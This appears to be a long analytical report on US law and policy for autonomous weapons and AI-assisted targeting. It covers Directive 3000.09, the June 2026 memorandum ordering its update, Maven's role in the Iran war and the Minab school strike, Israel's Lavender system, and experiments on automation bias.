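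The more precisely Congress and the President name the adversary, the permitted damage and the stopping point, the more plausible it is that people made the decision. Writing those limits could also change who takes part. Deeks observes that military lawyers now advise commanders during a conflict without consulting other agencies. Because programmers must build legal and policy choices into the software beforehand, diplomats and civilian lawyers have time to demand a role. For example, a State Department lawyer could help write the rules that a Patriot system's software applies, even though she cannot help its crew during an attack.

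In a policy brief for the Australian government, collected in Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (2025), Deeks calls for clear instructions from senior leaders on whether domestic law permits them to delegate force to autonomous systems, and under what standards. She also recommends that states hesitate to deploy machines that are no more accurate than people, since an adversary may forgive a human mistake more readily. States can apply this standard to missile defense, where engineers can test crews and machines against thousands of simulated missiles. It is much harder to apply to nuclear warning. There is no record of real nuclear attacks on which to compare people and machines, so a claim that the machine is more accurate would rest on simulations.

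### Whether only a person can hold command

Even a precise condition might not be enough if the law allows only people to receive command authority. Some legal texts suggest that it does. Section 301 of Title 3 lets the President delegate statutory functions only to certain senior officials, which excludes software. A combatant commander may assign command functions to "subordinate commanders". National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which Donald Trump signed in June 2026, describes the chain of command as made up of individuals.

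Even the executive branch's broadest claims about the President's freedom to choose his subordinates refer to people. *Can Congress Bar Fully Autonomous Nuclear Command and Control?* (Deeks and Waxman 2023) quotes an attorney general who told President Buchanan in 1860 that he could decide "what officer shall perform any particular duty". In 1996 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel claimed that the choice of "particular persons to perform specific command functions" belonged to the President. Neither opinion was about machines, so the wording is weak evidence that the law excludes them.

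A better reason to reserve command for people is that civilians have several ways to control the officer who holds it. The President appoints officers, and the Senate confirms the senior ones. An officer takes an oath to the Constitution and must obey lawful orders and refuse plainly criminal ones. The President can remove her from command, and a court-martial can try her. Engineers can disable a machine or rewrite its software, but nobody can put it on trial, and it has no career or liberty to lose.

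The argument also has a moral version. In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) holds that people who decide to harm others carry a burden even when the harm is justified, and that this burden must stay with the humans who decide when and how to use force. But Filler also thinks that a commander who refuses AI that could reasonably reduce civilian harm may be evading responsibility. The argument therefore supports keeping a person in command more strongly than it supports keeping machines out of the operation.

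The usual reply is that the machine does not need command authority, because it is an instrument of an officer who already has it. A captain who switches on an automatic gun is using her own authority to defend the ship, much as she would if she ordered a sailor, who need not be an officer, to fire. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (Annett and Giordano, 2025) supports this reply by noting that a system may perform particular functions autonomously without being autonomous as a whole. A gun that selects and tracks a missile by itself can still be part of a ship under human command.

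Deeks and Waxman think the executive branch would very likely go further and conclude that the President may choose any actor he wants for specific military functions, and that this actor logically might not have to be human. But that claim is hard to reconcile with the reply that the machine is only an instrument. A machine the President has chosen as the actor for a command function has received authority, so the objections about oaths and courts-martial apply. If it is only a tool, some person must hold the authority for everything it does.

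Calling a machine a tool does not expand its user's authority. A captain may shoot down a missile that threatens her ship, so she may use a machine to do it. She has no general power to begin a war, and switching on a machine cannot give her one. The same is true of a colonel who activates a cyber system able to cripple another country's power grid. A machine that could start a war must therefore be a tool of the President, or of someone to whom he has validly delegated that decision. Whether it can be described that way depends on the conditional-order argument, and on whether the President fixed enough in advance for the decision to be his.

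### Constitutional principle and what a court would enforce

The Office of Legal Counsel came close to stating a general principle in a 1981 opinion that Deeks and Waxman discuss. It called the President's powers as commander in chief "nondelegable", but added that he may arrange for civilian and military subordinates to make decisions in an emergency, so that the chain of command works "swiftly and effectively in time of crisis". On this view, a president may let others make military decisions but cannot give up ultimate responsibility for them.

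Applied to machines, this principle would probably rule out a system that the President could not stop. Such a system would put part of the armed forces outside his control, which would defeat the purpose of giving supreme command to one person. A system with narrow conditions and a working off switch is easier to defend, at least if he has time to use the switch. But the opinion is advice from executive branch lawyers about human subordinates, not a court ruling, and no court has tested whether it extends to software.

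Courts might never decide whether a machine can receive delegated authority to use force. *War Powers and the Return of Major Power Conflict*, an article in the University of Chicago Legal Forum, explains that since at least the Vietnam era, federal courts have often avoided ruling on war powers disputes, usually because Congress had not objected clearly enough. The article also reports strong historical evidence that the Framers expected the President to have some inherent authority to act in national self-defense. A president would almost certainly rely on that authority to justify an automatic response.

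A service member who refused to activate such a system could raise the issue of delegation at a court-martial, but would probably not get a ruling on it. In 2001 the highest military appeals court upheld the conviction of Michael New, an Army medic who had refused to wear United Nations insignia for a mission to Macedonia. The court accepted that the legality of the deployment was a political question, which courts leave to Congress and the President.

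A court would have much stronger grounds to rule against the President if Congress had specified who must make a decision and he had delegated it to a machine anyway. The Office of Legal Counsel conceded in 1981 that Congress can stop the President from delegating a duty it gave him by statute. The President would have a stronger case if he relied on his own constitutional power to repel an attack. Nobody knows which argument would win if a machine acted under both statutory and constitutional authority.

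Pentagon policy has not filled the gap. Leys found that the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 barely addressed the law on starting wars. It contained a general requirement to follow the law of war and some warnings about "unintended engagements". According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026), Trump's June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive so that AI respects the chain of command. An update could forbid particular machines or require a named officer to activate them, but a directive cannot settle what the Constitution allows a president to delegate.

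## What "human judgment over the use of force" requires

The current version of Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), regulates the weapons that American forces may develop, field and use. Other law governs the President's own authority. The directive requires designers of weapons with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every shot, though people often read that phrase as doing one or the other.

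### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". Its glossary defines an operator as a person. The definition of an autonomous weapon system includes weapons that a crew watches and can stop. The directive classes such a weapon as "operator-supervised" if its design lets the crew end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

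A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator". It may still find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones she has selected, time the shot and steer itself to impact. Missiles that lock on to a target only after launch count as semi-autonomous if crews use them in ways that make it likely that the seeker will find only the selected targets when it switches on.

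A "specific target group" is a discrete group, such as a particular flotilla of enemy ships, not a type of target, such as one model of tank. A drone sent against three destroyers that a patrol aircraft has just found is semi-autonomous, but the same drone sent against any destroyer of the same class is autonomous.

Tan wants the Pentagon to tighten this definition and gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered for cover by the time the swarm arrives, and Tan asks whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. The glossary settles part of this question, because drones that attack any tank of the right model are selecting targets by type. It does not help much if the drones have followed some of the original tanks and lost others. The Pentagon also has to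 classify the weapon years before anyone knows how a particular formation will behave.

The directive excludes cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, and any system that is not a weapon. It would not cover Nixon's minefield or a cyber system that counterattacks by itself. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 text, defended the cyber exclusion in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). He said that other policies already governed cyber systems and that the department saw no need to add a requirement in the directive. As a result, cyber systems, which are the most likely to respond to another state at machine speed, do not need approval under the directive.

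### How much judgment is appropriate

The judgment requirement applies to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It governs their design but does not specify when a person must exercise judgment. A commander might do so before launch by choosing the area, duration and kind of target, or an operator might approve each attack.

The directive never defines "appropriate". According to Tan, the US Mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment changes with the circumstances. This reasoning has some merit. One rule has to cover both a ship's gun with seconds to stop a missile and a drone that searches for hours, and requiring approval for every shot would make the gun useless. But the word gives reviewers no standard to apply, so two honest officials could reach opposite conclusions about the same weapon.

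CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision that the phrase "human in the loop" had never appeared in the Pentagon's policy, and the revision did not add it. In June 2026, a Pentagon official told NOTUS that, according to the directive, the military had never used autonomous capabilities without a person in the loop (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The official may have been describing practice, but the statement is wrong about the text. The directive defines weapons that fire without further action by an operator and sets out how to get them approved.

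The directive permits an offensive, fully autonomous weapon once the right officials have approved it. Tan, though, thinks a natural reading of the directive is that the military does not currently authorize any such weapon. That may be true of what the military has fielded.

The directive also requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing. The directive sets no maximum time or area, so the people planning the mission set the limits. The controls must show trained operators which actions are theirs and which the system will perform, report the system's status, and provide a clear way to switch functions on and off. Anyone who authorizes, directs or operates the weapon must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

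The testing duties apply to both kinds of weapon, whichever purchasing route the Pentagon uses. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and look for behavior that nobody designed or expected. If the weapon uses AI, they must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data. Software changes require further testing to confirm they have not weakened critical safety features. The service that owns the weapon must also monitor it for changes in design or surroundings that call for new tests.

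The directive allows for some unintended engagements. It defines minimizing failures as reducing such engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for setting minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but gives no figures.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed ten officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the responsible AI tenets in a 2021 Pentagon memo. The division that teaches staff about the guidelines had filled three of its ten authorized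 posts. The sample is tiny, some projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons, so the survey does not prove that anyone broke the directive. But monitoring is an explicit duty for weapons, and an official who does not know whether it will happen has probably not planned for it.

### Who must approve the weapon

An autonomous weapon needs two rounds of senior approval unless it falls into an exempt class. The Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it before formal development, which begins roughly when engineers stop reducing technical risk and start building the real product. Before fielding, the Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman must approve it again, this time with the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment instead of the Under Secretary for Research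 and Engineering. Fielding means making the weapon available for operational use, so a weapon sent to a war zone needs this second approval even if the Pentagon still calls it a prototype.

None of these officials is in the chain of command. They can allow the armed forces to have a weapon, but they cannot order anyone to use it.

The senior review is not required for:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to operate autonomously
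- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people on them, or crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles, by attacking equipment during sudden or massed attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that attack equipment to defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as a jammer.

The defensive exemptions cover systems such as the Phalanx gun and the Patriot in automatic mode, but these weapons must still meet the requirements on human judgment, testing and legal review.

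In cases of "urgent military need", the Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive the senior review at the request of any of the four officials who take part in it. The waiver does not cover the judgment requirement or the testing duties, which are in other parts of the directive, so the deputy secretary could field a weapon without the other officials' agreement but could not lawfully skip testing it. The waiver has no expiry date, and the directive does not define urgency or require anyone to tell Congress. The Institute for Law & AI lists a provision on the waiver policy among recent defense legislation.

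The public has little information about how the review works in practice. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) cites a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through it. Asked at a January 2023 briefing whether any had done so since, a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual systems. A spokesperson gave much the same answer in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The Pentagon may have approved several weapons or none, and outsiders cannot tell whether the review is demanding.

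### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The 2012 edition already contained the central phrase about appropriate levels of human judgment. The Pentagon issued another version in 2017, but the first major update came in 2023. Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the original, comments on the new text in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*.

The directive grew from 15 pages to 24, adding the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, a flow chart for deciding whether a weapon needs the senior review, and a working group to advise the reviewers. Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023) drew on conversations with experts and advocates and concluded that the changes imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons and made an obscure process easier to follow. Human Rights Watch agreed that the policy had not changed radically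 but considered it an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks.

Some small edits in the 2023 edition matter more than its added pages. The exemptions from review, which in 2012 covered the defense of crewed platforms and bases, now also cover the defense of drones. The Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs replaced the Chairman in the approval process. The 2012 text also prohibited semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles from selecting new targets if they lost communications. The 2023 text omits this rule, although a weapon designed to do this would now count as autonomous and need the review.

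The 2023 list of exclusions also adds systems that are not weapons, making it explicit that the directive does not cover software that only recommends targets. The older list, reproduced by GlobalSpec, a standards catalog, does not mention non-weapon systems.

### A hypothetical anti-ship drone

Suppose the Navy wants a small armed drone that a destroyer can launch toward a patch of sea 150 miles away. The drone searches for up to three hours, compares the ships it detects with stored radar and camera profiles, and dives into any ship that matches a certain class of enemy frigate. The designers expect the enemy to jam the radio link, so they assume nobody can contact the drone after launch.

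The program's managers could call the drone semi-autonomous and avoid the senior review only if an operator selected the targets on every mission. An operator does so when sending the drone against a particular group of frigates that a patrol aircraft has found, provided the drone will arrive before other ships can enter the area. When the Navy sends the drone to look for any frigate of that class, the drone selects the targets, so a weapon with both modes needs the review.

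If the managers dropped the search mode, the same airframe would not need approval. Tan describes something similar in Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves, although Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. Classifying weapons by intended use is sensible as long as they are used as intended, so the directive requires combatant commanders to get specific approval before using or modifying a weapon in ways that fall outside the exempt classes.

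The defensive exemptions don't apply to the Navy's drones either, because hunting ships 150 miles away is not local defense against an attack in progress, and operators cannot supervise the drones without being able to contact them.

The three reviewers check the design before formal development begins. The commander must be able to set the search area, the time limit and the class of ship. Since the drone cannot ask for more input, it must end the mission when it reaches a limit, perhaps by disarming its warhead and ditching. The design and the plan for using it must also account for the risk to ferries, fishing boats and hospital ships. The Navy also needs a credible test plan and a preliminary legal review.

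The tests should include tricks an enemy could use to confuse the drones, such as towing barges fitted with metal reflectors that look like frigates on radar, or sailing its frigates close to tankers. If the drones share what they detect, testers also need to check whether one drone's mistake can spread to the rest. Before the drone is fielded, the reviewers look at the test results, operator training, monitoring plans and a final legal review. They must also be confident that engineers can reprogram the drone fast enough to correct bad behavior discovered in service.

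Suppose the reviewers approve the system, and a year later the Navy wants to use it in a busy strait and add landing ships to its targets. Both changes affect what the reviewers approved. If the new version differs "substantially", it needs both rounds of approval again. A small improvement to the camera software probably wouldn't require them. The Navy can ask the working group for advice on cases in between.

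On the day of an attack, the officer who launches the drone uses her judgment before it leaves her ship, choosing the area, the hour and the class of target from the latest information about traffic. That could well satisfy the directive, even though she will never see the ship the drone hits. Her authority to attack comes from her orders and the rules of engagement.

### Hold, tight and free

The directive contains no ready-made way for a commander to change, from hour to hour, how much a weapon may decide. Air defense units have had one for decades. A commander gives them a weapons control status, which is one of three standing orders:

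- *Weapons hold*: crews may fire only in self-defense or on a formal order.
- *Weapons tight*: crews may fire only at targets they have positively identified as hostile.
- *Weapons free*: crews may fire at any target they have not positively identified as friendly.

The commander can set a different status for each area, period or type of aircraft, for example "tight" for airplanes and "free" for small drones over a base. In American practice, a subordinate may generally make the status stricter for his own unit but not looser. The rules of engagement apply whatever the status. By changing the status, a commander can move the engagement decision up or down the chain of command without a new law or weapon.

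A force could apply the same three orders to autonomous weapons. An officer could launch the anti-ship drone on hold during a crisis, change it to tight when fighting starts, and return it to hold when diplomats agree on a ceasefire. Everyone in her force would already know the terms, and a record of each change would show who had loosened the controls.

On the open sea with little civilian traffic, *tight* carries over fairly well. Warships are large, few and hard to disguise completely, and most merchant ships broadcast their identity. Engineers can define "positively identified as hostile" as a match with a stored profile at a chosen confidence level, then measure how often the drone is wrong. *Hold* also works, but it makes the drone semi-autonomous and requires a radio link so that an operator can order an attack.

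*Free* works badly as an order to a drone even here. A drone that applied the words literally would sink a neutral tanker, because the tanker is not a friendly warship. A human crew given the same order would leave the tanker alone, because they know that neutral ships are protected. The programmers would have to add that exception, and others for hospital ships and for warships that have surrendered.

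Commanders may also need to change the order after launch. A radio message can put a gun crew back on hold in seconds, but a jammed drone keeps the status it had at launch. The directive's limits on time and area then ensure that the drone's permission expires even though commanders can't change its status. A three-hour permission may be tolerable in a war at sea, but it would be far too long while two governments were negotiating a ceasefire.

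A crowded city is much harder. Instead of a frigate, the drone might have to identify a man with a rifle, who could be an enemy fighter, a fighter who has decided to surrender, a police officer or a shopkeeper guarding his door. A person can also cease to be a lawful target by dropping his rifle while the weapon is on its way, a change that rarely happens with a frigate. No stored profile amounts to positive identification in these conditions, so the software could not reliably apply *tight*, and *free* would be indefensible. That leaves *hold*, with an operator selecting each target. An exception might be reasonable for equipment that has no civilian counterpart, such as a rocket launcher in the act of firing, although a drone that recognized the launcher perfectly could still fail to detect a family sheltering beside it.

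The objection behind these difficulties is that weapons control status assumes a human gunner. Three short orders are enough because the gunner can recognize a case the commander did not foresee. A gunner on weapons free who sees an unidentified plane trailing smoke and lowering its landing gear may guess that it is trying to land, and wait. In that case, software can draw only on what its developers and their training data have given it.

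Human gunners don't always do better, particularly when they see only what the machine shows them. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq and killed both of its crew. The system had classified the plane as an incoming missile, and the soldiers had about a minute to decide. A person with only a symbol on a screen and little time can't exercise much of the judgment that the objection relies on. So the objection is weak for missile defense, stronger for a drone hunting ships, and strongest in the city.

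Engineers could meet part of it by making the weapon return to hold whenever an object fits none of its profiles well. This would help with the unfamiliar ship, but not with a decoy that fits a profile perfectly.

Even on the open sea, *tight* presupposes a known enemy, and a ship's captain has no authority to let a drone choose one.

### The update ordered in June 2026

Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon until about 3 September to update the directive. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the memorandum requires annual reviews to keep the directive current with AI. Small Wars Journal (2026) adds that autonomous weapons are to be used in line with "operational authorities" as well as the chain of command. The directive's 2023 text mentions commanders and operators but specifies no rank, so an update could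 usefully state who may activate each kind of weapon.

News and web searches on 4 December 2026 found no updated text and no report that the Pentagon had issued one. The Pentagon may have finished the update without announcing it, as it did with the revised targeting doctrine in April. Nobody outside the government can yet tell whether the new version keeps the judgment requirement or the senior review.

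Most of the debate took place before the deadline. In a letter to Hegseth dated 12 June, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, warned that a hurried update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He worried about any revision that compressed testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment, and he quoted the memorandum's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". His more original argument was that an adversary could have a reason to trick a poorly tested weapon into accidentally killing an ally's civilians, because the ally might then withdraw permission for American forces to use its territory or airspace.

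In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego asked six questions and requested answers by 26 June. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, whether the Pentagon had assessed the threat to its bases, and how it was balancing speed against the risk of manipulation. He also asked what protected civilians in host countries, whether allies had been briefed on autonomous weapons in or crossing their territory, and which staff were responsible for preventing civilian harm. About a week after sending the letter, he told NOTUS that he had received no reply.

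Others were less worried about a revision. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology may be out of date within six months and has to reflect what adversaries are building. Horowitz said he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons, and that the 2023 text was written to adapt to new technology. He would rather see Congress guarantee the human role in decisions to use force. The Senate's draft defense bill would put some of the directive's testing rules into law. Both men have a point about flexibility, but it also allows safeguards to be removed quickly, and Horowitz's preference for legislation suggests that he sees this too.

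Tan asked for the definitions to be updated, not completely rewritten. Besides the scattered tanks, Tan raises what Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which AI systems plan and carry out several steps of an operation. The directive's rules apply to individual weapons. If software on a command network picks the targets and passes them to ordinary missiles, each missile might look semi-autonomous even though no person selected its target. The current text partly covers this, because an operator must select a semi-autonomous weapon's targets, and an operator is a person. But reviewers would still have to examine the whole network to discover that no person had selected the targets, and the flow chart starts from a single weapon.

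The Pentagon has meanwhile sped up related approvals. On 28 September Hegseth signed a memorandum on counter-drone weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that lawyers should now complete their reviews of these weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information, and that the services may not repeat a safety review unless a material change creates new risk. Many of these weapons are probably exempt from the senior review because they attack equipment in local defense and an operator supervises them. For those that are exempt, the legal and safety reviews make up much of the remaining scrutiny.

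Two days later Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters that would bring together the military's scattered drone programs. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that its organizers want it to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and to "rapidly build and sustain" large numbers of cheap uncrewed systems. The senior review suits a program that produces one weapon and changes it occasionally. If the new command fields dozens of autonomous weapons and revises their software every few weeks, the reviewers will often have to decide which changes are substantial enough to need new approval. A loose standard would let a weapon change a great deal after approval, while a strict one could overwhelm the three officials or encourage frequent use of the waiver.

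## When a person approves what an AI system recommends

Because Directive 3000.09 does not cover software that only recommends targets, the main safeguard on such software is the person who accepts or rejects its recommendations. That safeguard can be strong or almost useless, depending on what the person knows and how much time they have.

Formal authority over a strike belongs to the person who may lawfully order or refuse it. Effective authority belongs to whoever's judgment determines what happens. A commander who decides for herself what to attack has both. If she approves a target that other people or a program picked, and has no way to check it, she has only formal authority.

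An officer's effective authority depends on whether she would have rejected a bad recommendation, and her approval rate does not show this. If she approves a thousand recommendations out of a thousand, she may have examined each one and found it sound, or she may have approved them all without examining any.

An officer's effective authority may pass to another person rather than to a machine. That person could be the engineer who sets the confidence threshold at which the software labels a truck a missile launcher, or the analyst who maintains a database of enemy sites. Neither of them can order a strike, and they may be outside the chain of command.

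### How Maven produces a list of targets

The software company Palantir built the Pentagon's main program of this kind, the Maven Smart System. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analyzing data. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven with only twenty people, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had needed more than two thousand.

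Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes Maven's main functions. In outline, a system of this kind works in six steps, and people can intervene in each:

1. *Collection.* The program brings satellite images, radar data, reports from human sources and other feeds into one place. People decide which sources to connect, and reviewers may never see information from a source that nobody connected.
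2. *Detection.* Computer vision software searches the images for objects it has learned to recognize, such as launchers or aircraft, and scores each match. Someone sets the score a match needs to go forward. A low threshold produces more false alarms, and a high one misses more real targets.
3. *Matching.* The program compares what it has found with records of known sites. A language model, such as Anthropic's Claude, can summarize the relevant documents. Analysts can correct a record if they know it is wrong.
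4. *Ranking.* The program proposes targets and puts them in order. The commander's objectives determine what should come first, and military lawyers can have protected sites removed.
5. *Pairing.* The program suggests how to strike each target, down to the fuel and munitions required. Planners can choose something else.
6. *Approval.* The commander, or an officer with delegated authority, approves the target, rejects it or asks for more information.

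A faulty data source in the first step or a changed threshold in the second can affect thousands of recommendations, while a rejection in the last step removes one target. Yet official assurances about human control usually refer to that step.

The software's accuracy also varies with the conditions. According to 2024 figures in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), Maven was right about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad conditions, it was right less than 30 percent of the time. The software has probably improved a lot since then, but an officer still needs to know how it performs in the conditions she faces.

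Albergotti's sources said that the military currently uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. A fixed site, such as a known naval base, would normally come from a list that the United States has built over decades. Central Command maintains the list, military lawyers examine it, and reviewers look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike.

### The Iran war and the school in Minab

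Admiral Cooper confirmed that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to process data during the Iran campaign, and said the tools cut some work from hours or days to seconds. Arab News also quotes him saying that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Cooper did not name the tools. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, Maven identified the highest-priority targets and helped choose the weapons. Claude, working inside Maven, reportedly suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day (The Decoder, *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*). American forces struck a similar number of targets that day, but this does not prove that they were the ones Claude suggested.

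Cooper's assurance is about formal authority, so it would be true whether an officer spent ten hours or ten seconds on each target.

On 28 February, the first day of the war, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Reports differ on the death toll. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), based on reporting by Drop Site News, says at least 156 people died, including 120 children and 26 teachers. Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reports at least 168 deaths, more than 100 of them children under 12. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026), published in March, puts the toll at 175 or more.

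The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval installation. It had been inside the compound until a wall separated it sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images. By the time of the war, it had its own website. According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report, an American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and flagged them in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. People reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. The images used for the strike were reportedly seven years old.

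More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether it had used Maven to identify the school as a target. Albergotti's sources, who were former officials and people familiar with the campaign, blamed the analysts who had compiled the target list, not AI. But the Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a later Bloomberg story from October, reports that Pentagon investigators identified flawed intelligence, outdated images and "an over-reliance on artificial intelligence" as contributing causes.

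Both accounts could be right. Analysts may have left a stale record in the database, and officers may then have trusted a program that presented it as a current target. But the story does not specify which program officers relied on too much, or at which step. Investigators have reportedly found that AI played a role, but the government has not disclosed one. The Pentagon had not published the investigation by mid-October, when an official said it was still under way, and Hegseth's advisers reportedly wanted to hold the report until after the November elections. Anthropic's chief executive told Bloomberg that he did not know whether the company's software had helped select targets in Iran, according to Amnesty International USA.

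None of these accounts suggests that a machine ordered the strike. If the usual procedure was followed, reviewers had a day or two to recheck the target, far longer than most people worried about AI assume. But even with a week, they could still have missed the school if all they had was the old record. The officers who approved the attack had formal authority, but much of the effective authority lay with whoever had last updated the database. The Defense Intelligence Agency oversees that database but does not order strikes.

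Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because a simple internet search would have found the school. Later tests by Vals, which evaluates AI models, make that doubtful. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* reports that many models labeled the school a military objective from satellite images taken as recently as 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did so most often, and Anthropic replied that the tests measured image recognition, not the model's competence in any real operation. The tests do not contradict Albergotti's point about internet searches, since a school beside a naval base may look military from above but still appear in a business directory. Software can catch such errors only if someone gives it the right information to check.

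### The Israeli systems in Gaza

Israel has used several AI systems in Gaza, including two that help generate targets, Habsora (known in English as the Gospel) and Lavender. Arab News cites unconfirmed reports that analysts went from producing about 50 targets a year to as many as 100 a day.

Most of the detailed claims about Lavender come from an April 2024 investigation by Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine and Local Call, which relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. It reported a target list of 37,000 people, an error rate of 10 percent, and approvals that took about 20 seconds. The Israeli military called the figures "baseless in fact". It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its systems were designed to aid human analysts, not replace them. The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, reviews the dispute.

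Kahn and colleagues also think the claim that operators had only seconds to decide was probably wrong. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they say the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders were willing to accept. This answers the charge that machines were choosing whom to kill, but it does not show that the people approving individual strikes had much influence. A commander who decides that a given level of confidence is enough has in effect made part of the decision about every person above that level. The officer who later approves a name might add little to that decision, even if she spends ten minutes on it.

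The Cove reasonably argues that an army using such systems at scale needs a written procedure for human review, however long each approval takes. If the Israeli military had such a procedure, it has not documented it in a way that outsiders can check.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it came from a machine. Either error can kill people. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the American cruiser Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

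Their own experiment tested 236 West Point cadets in May 2025. The cadets had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from its wings and tail. They then received advice, described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or younger who had attended university. They were among the 9,000 adults in nine countries whom Horowitz and Kahn had surveyed for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023).

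In the easier rounds, where participants could work out the right answer from the image, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9.0 percent. But these percentages include trials in which the advice was correct. When the researchers looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, they estimated that cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent.

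The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. That figure probably overstates their distrust of AI, because the trials counted seem to include those in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer, leaving nothing to change. The 236 cadets each played five easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44 percent of rounds, which would give roughly 519 trials with AI advice of any kind, and the paper counts 516. The paper acknowledges that it cannot fully separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer.

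The cadets did respond sensibly to information about the adviser's quality. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of trials when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when the survey described it as still in testing.

Still, the experiment made independent judgment easier than it would be in a targeting cell, because each cadet had to answer before seeing the advice. An officer reviewing a ranked list sees the recommendation first. The cadets also had only a little course credit at stake. The experiment could not measure errors of omission, such as missing a threat because the software gave no alert.

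A larger study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a close replica of a real targeting system (abstract reprinted in Schneier, *AI for Military Support*, 2026). It found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the researchers say participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers, though more detailed information removed the difference. They found no automation bias in this setting, but warn that this is a single study with clear limitations.

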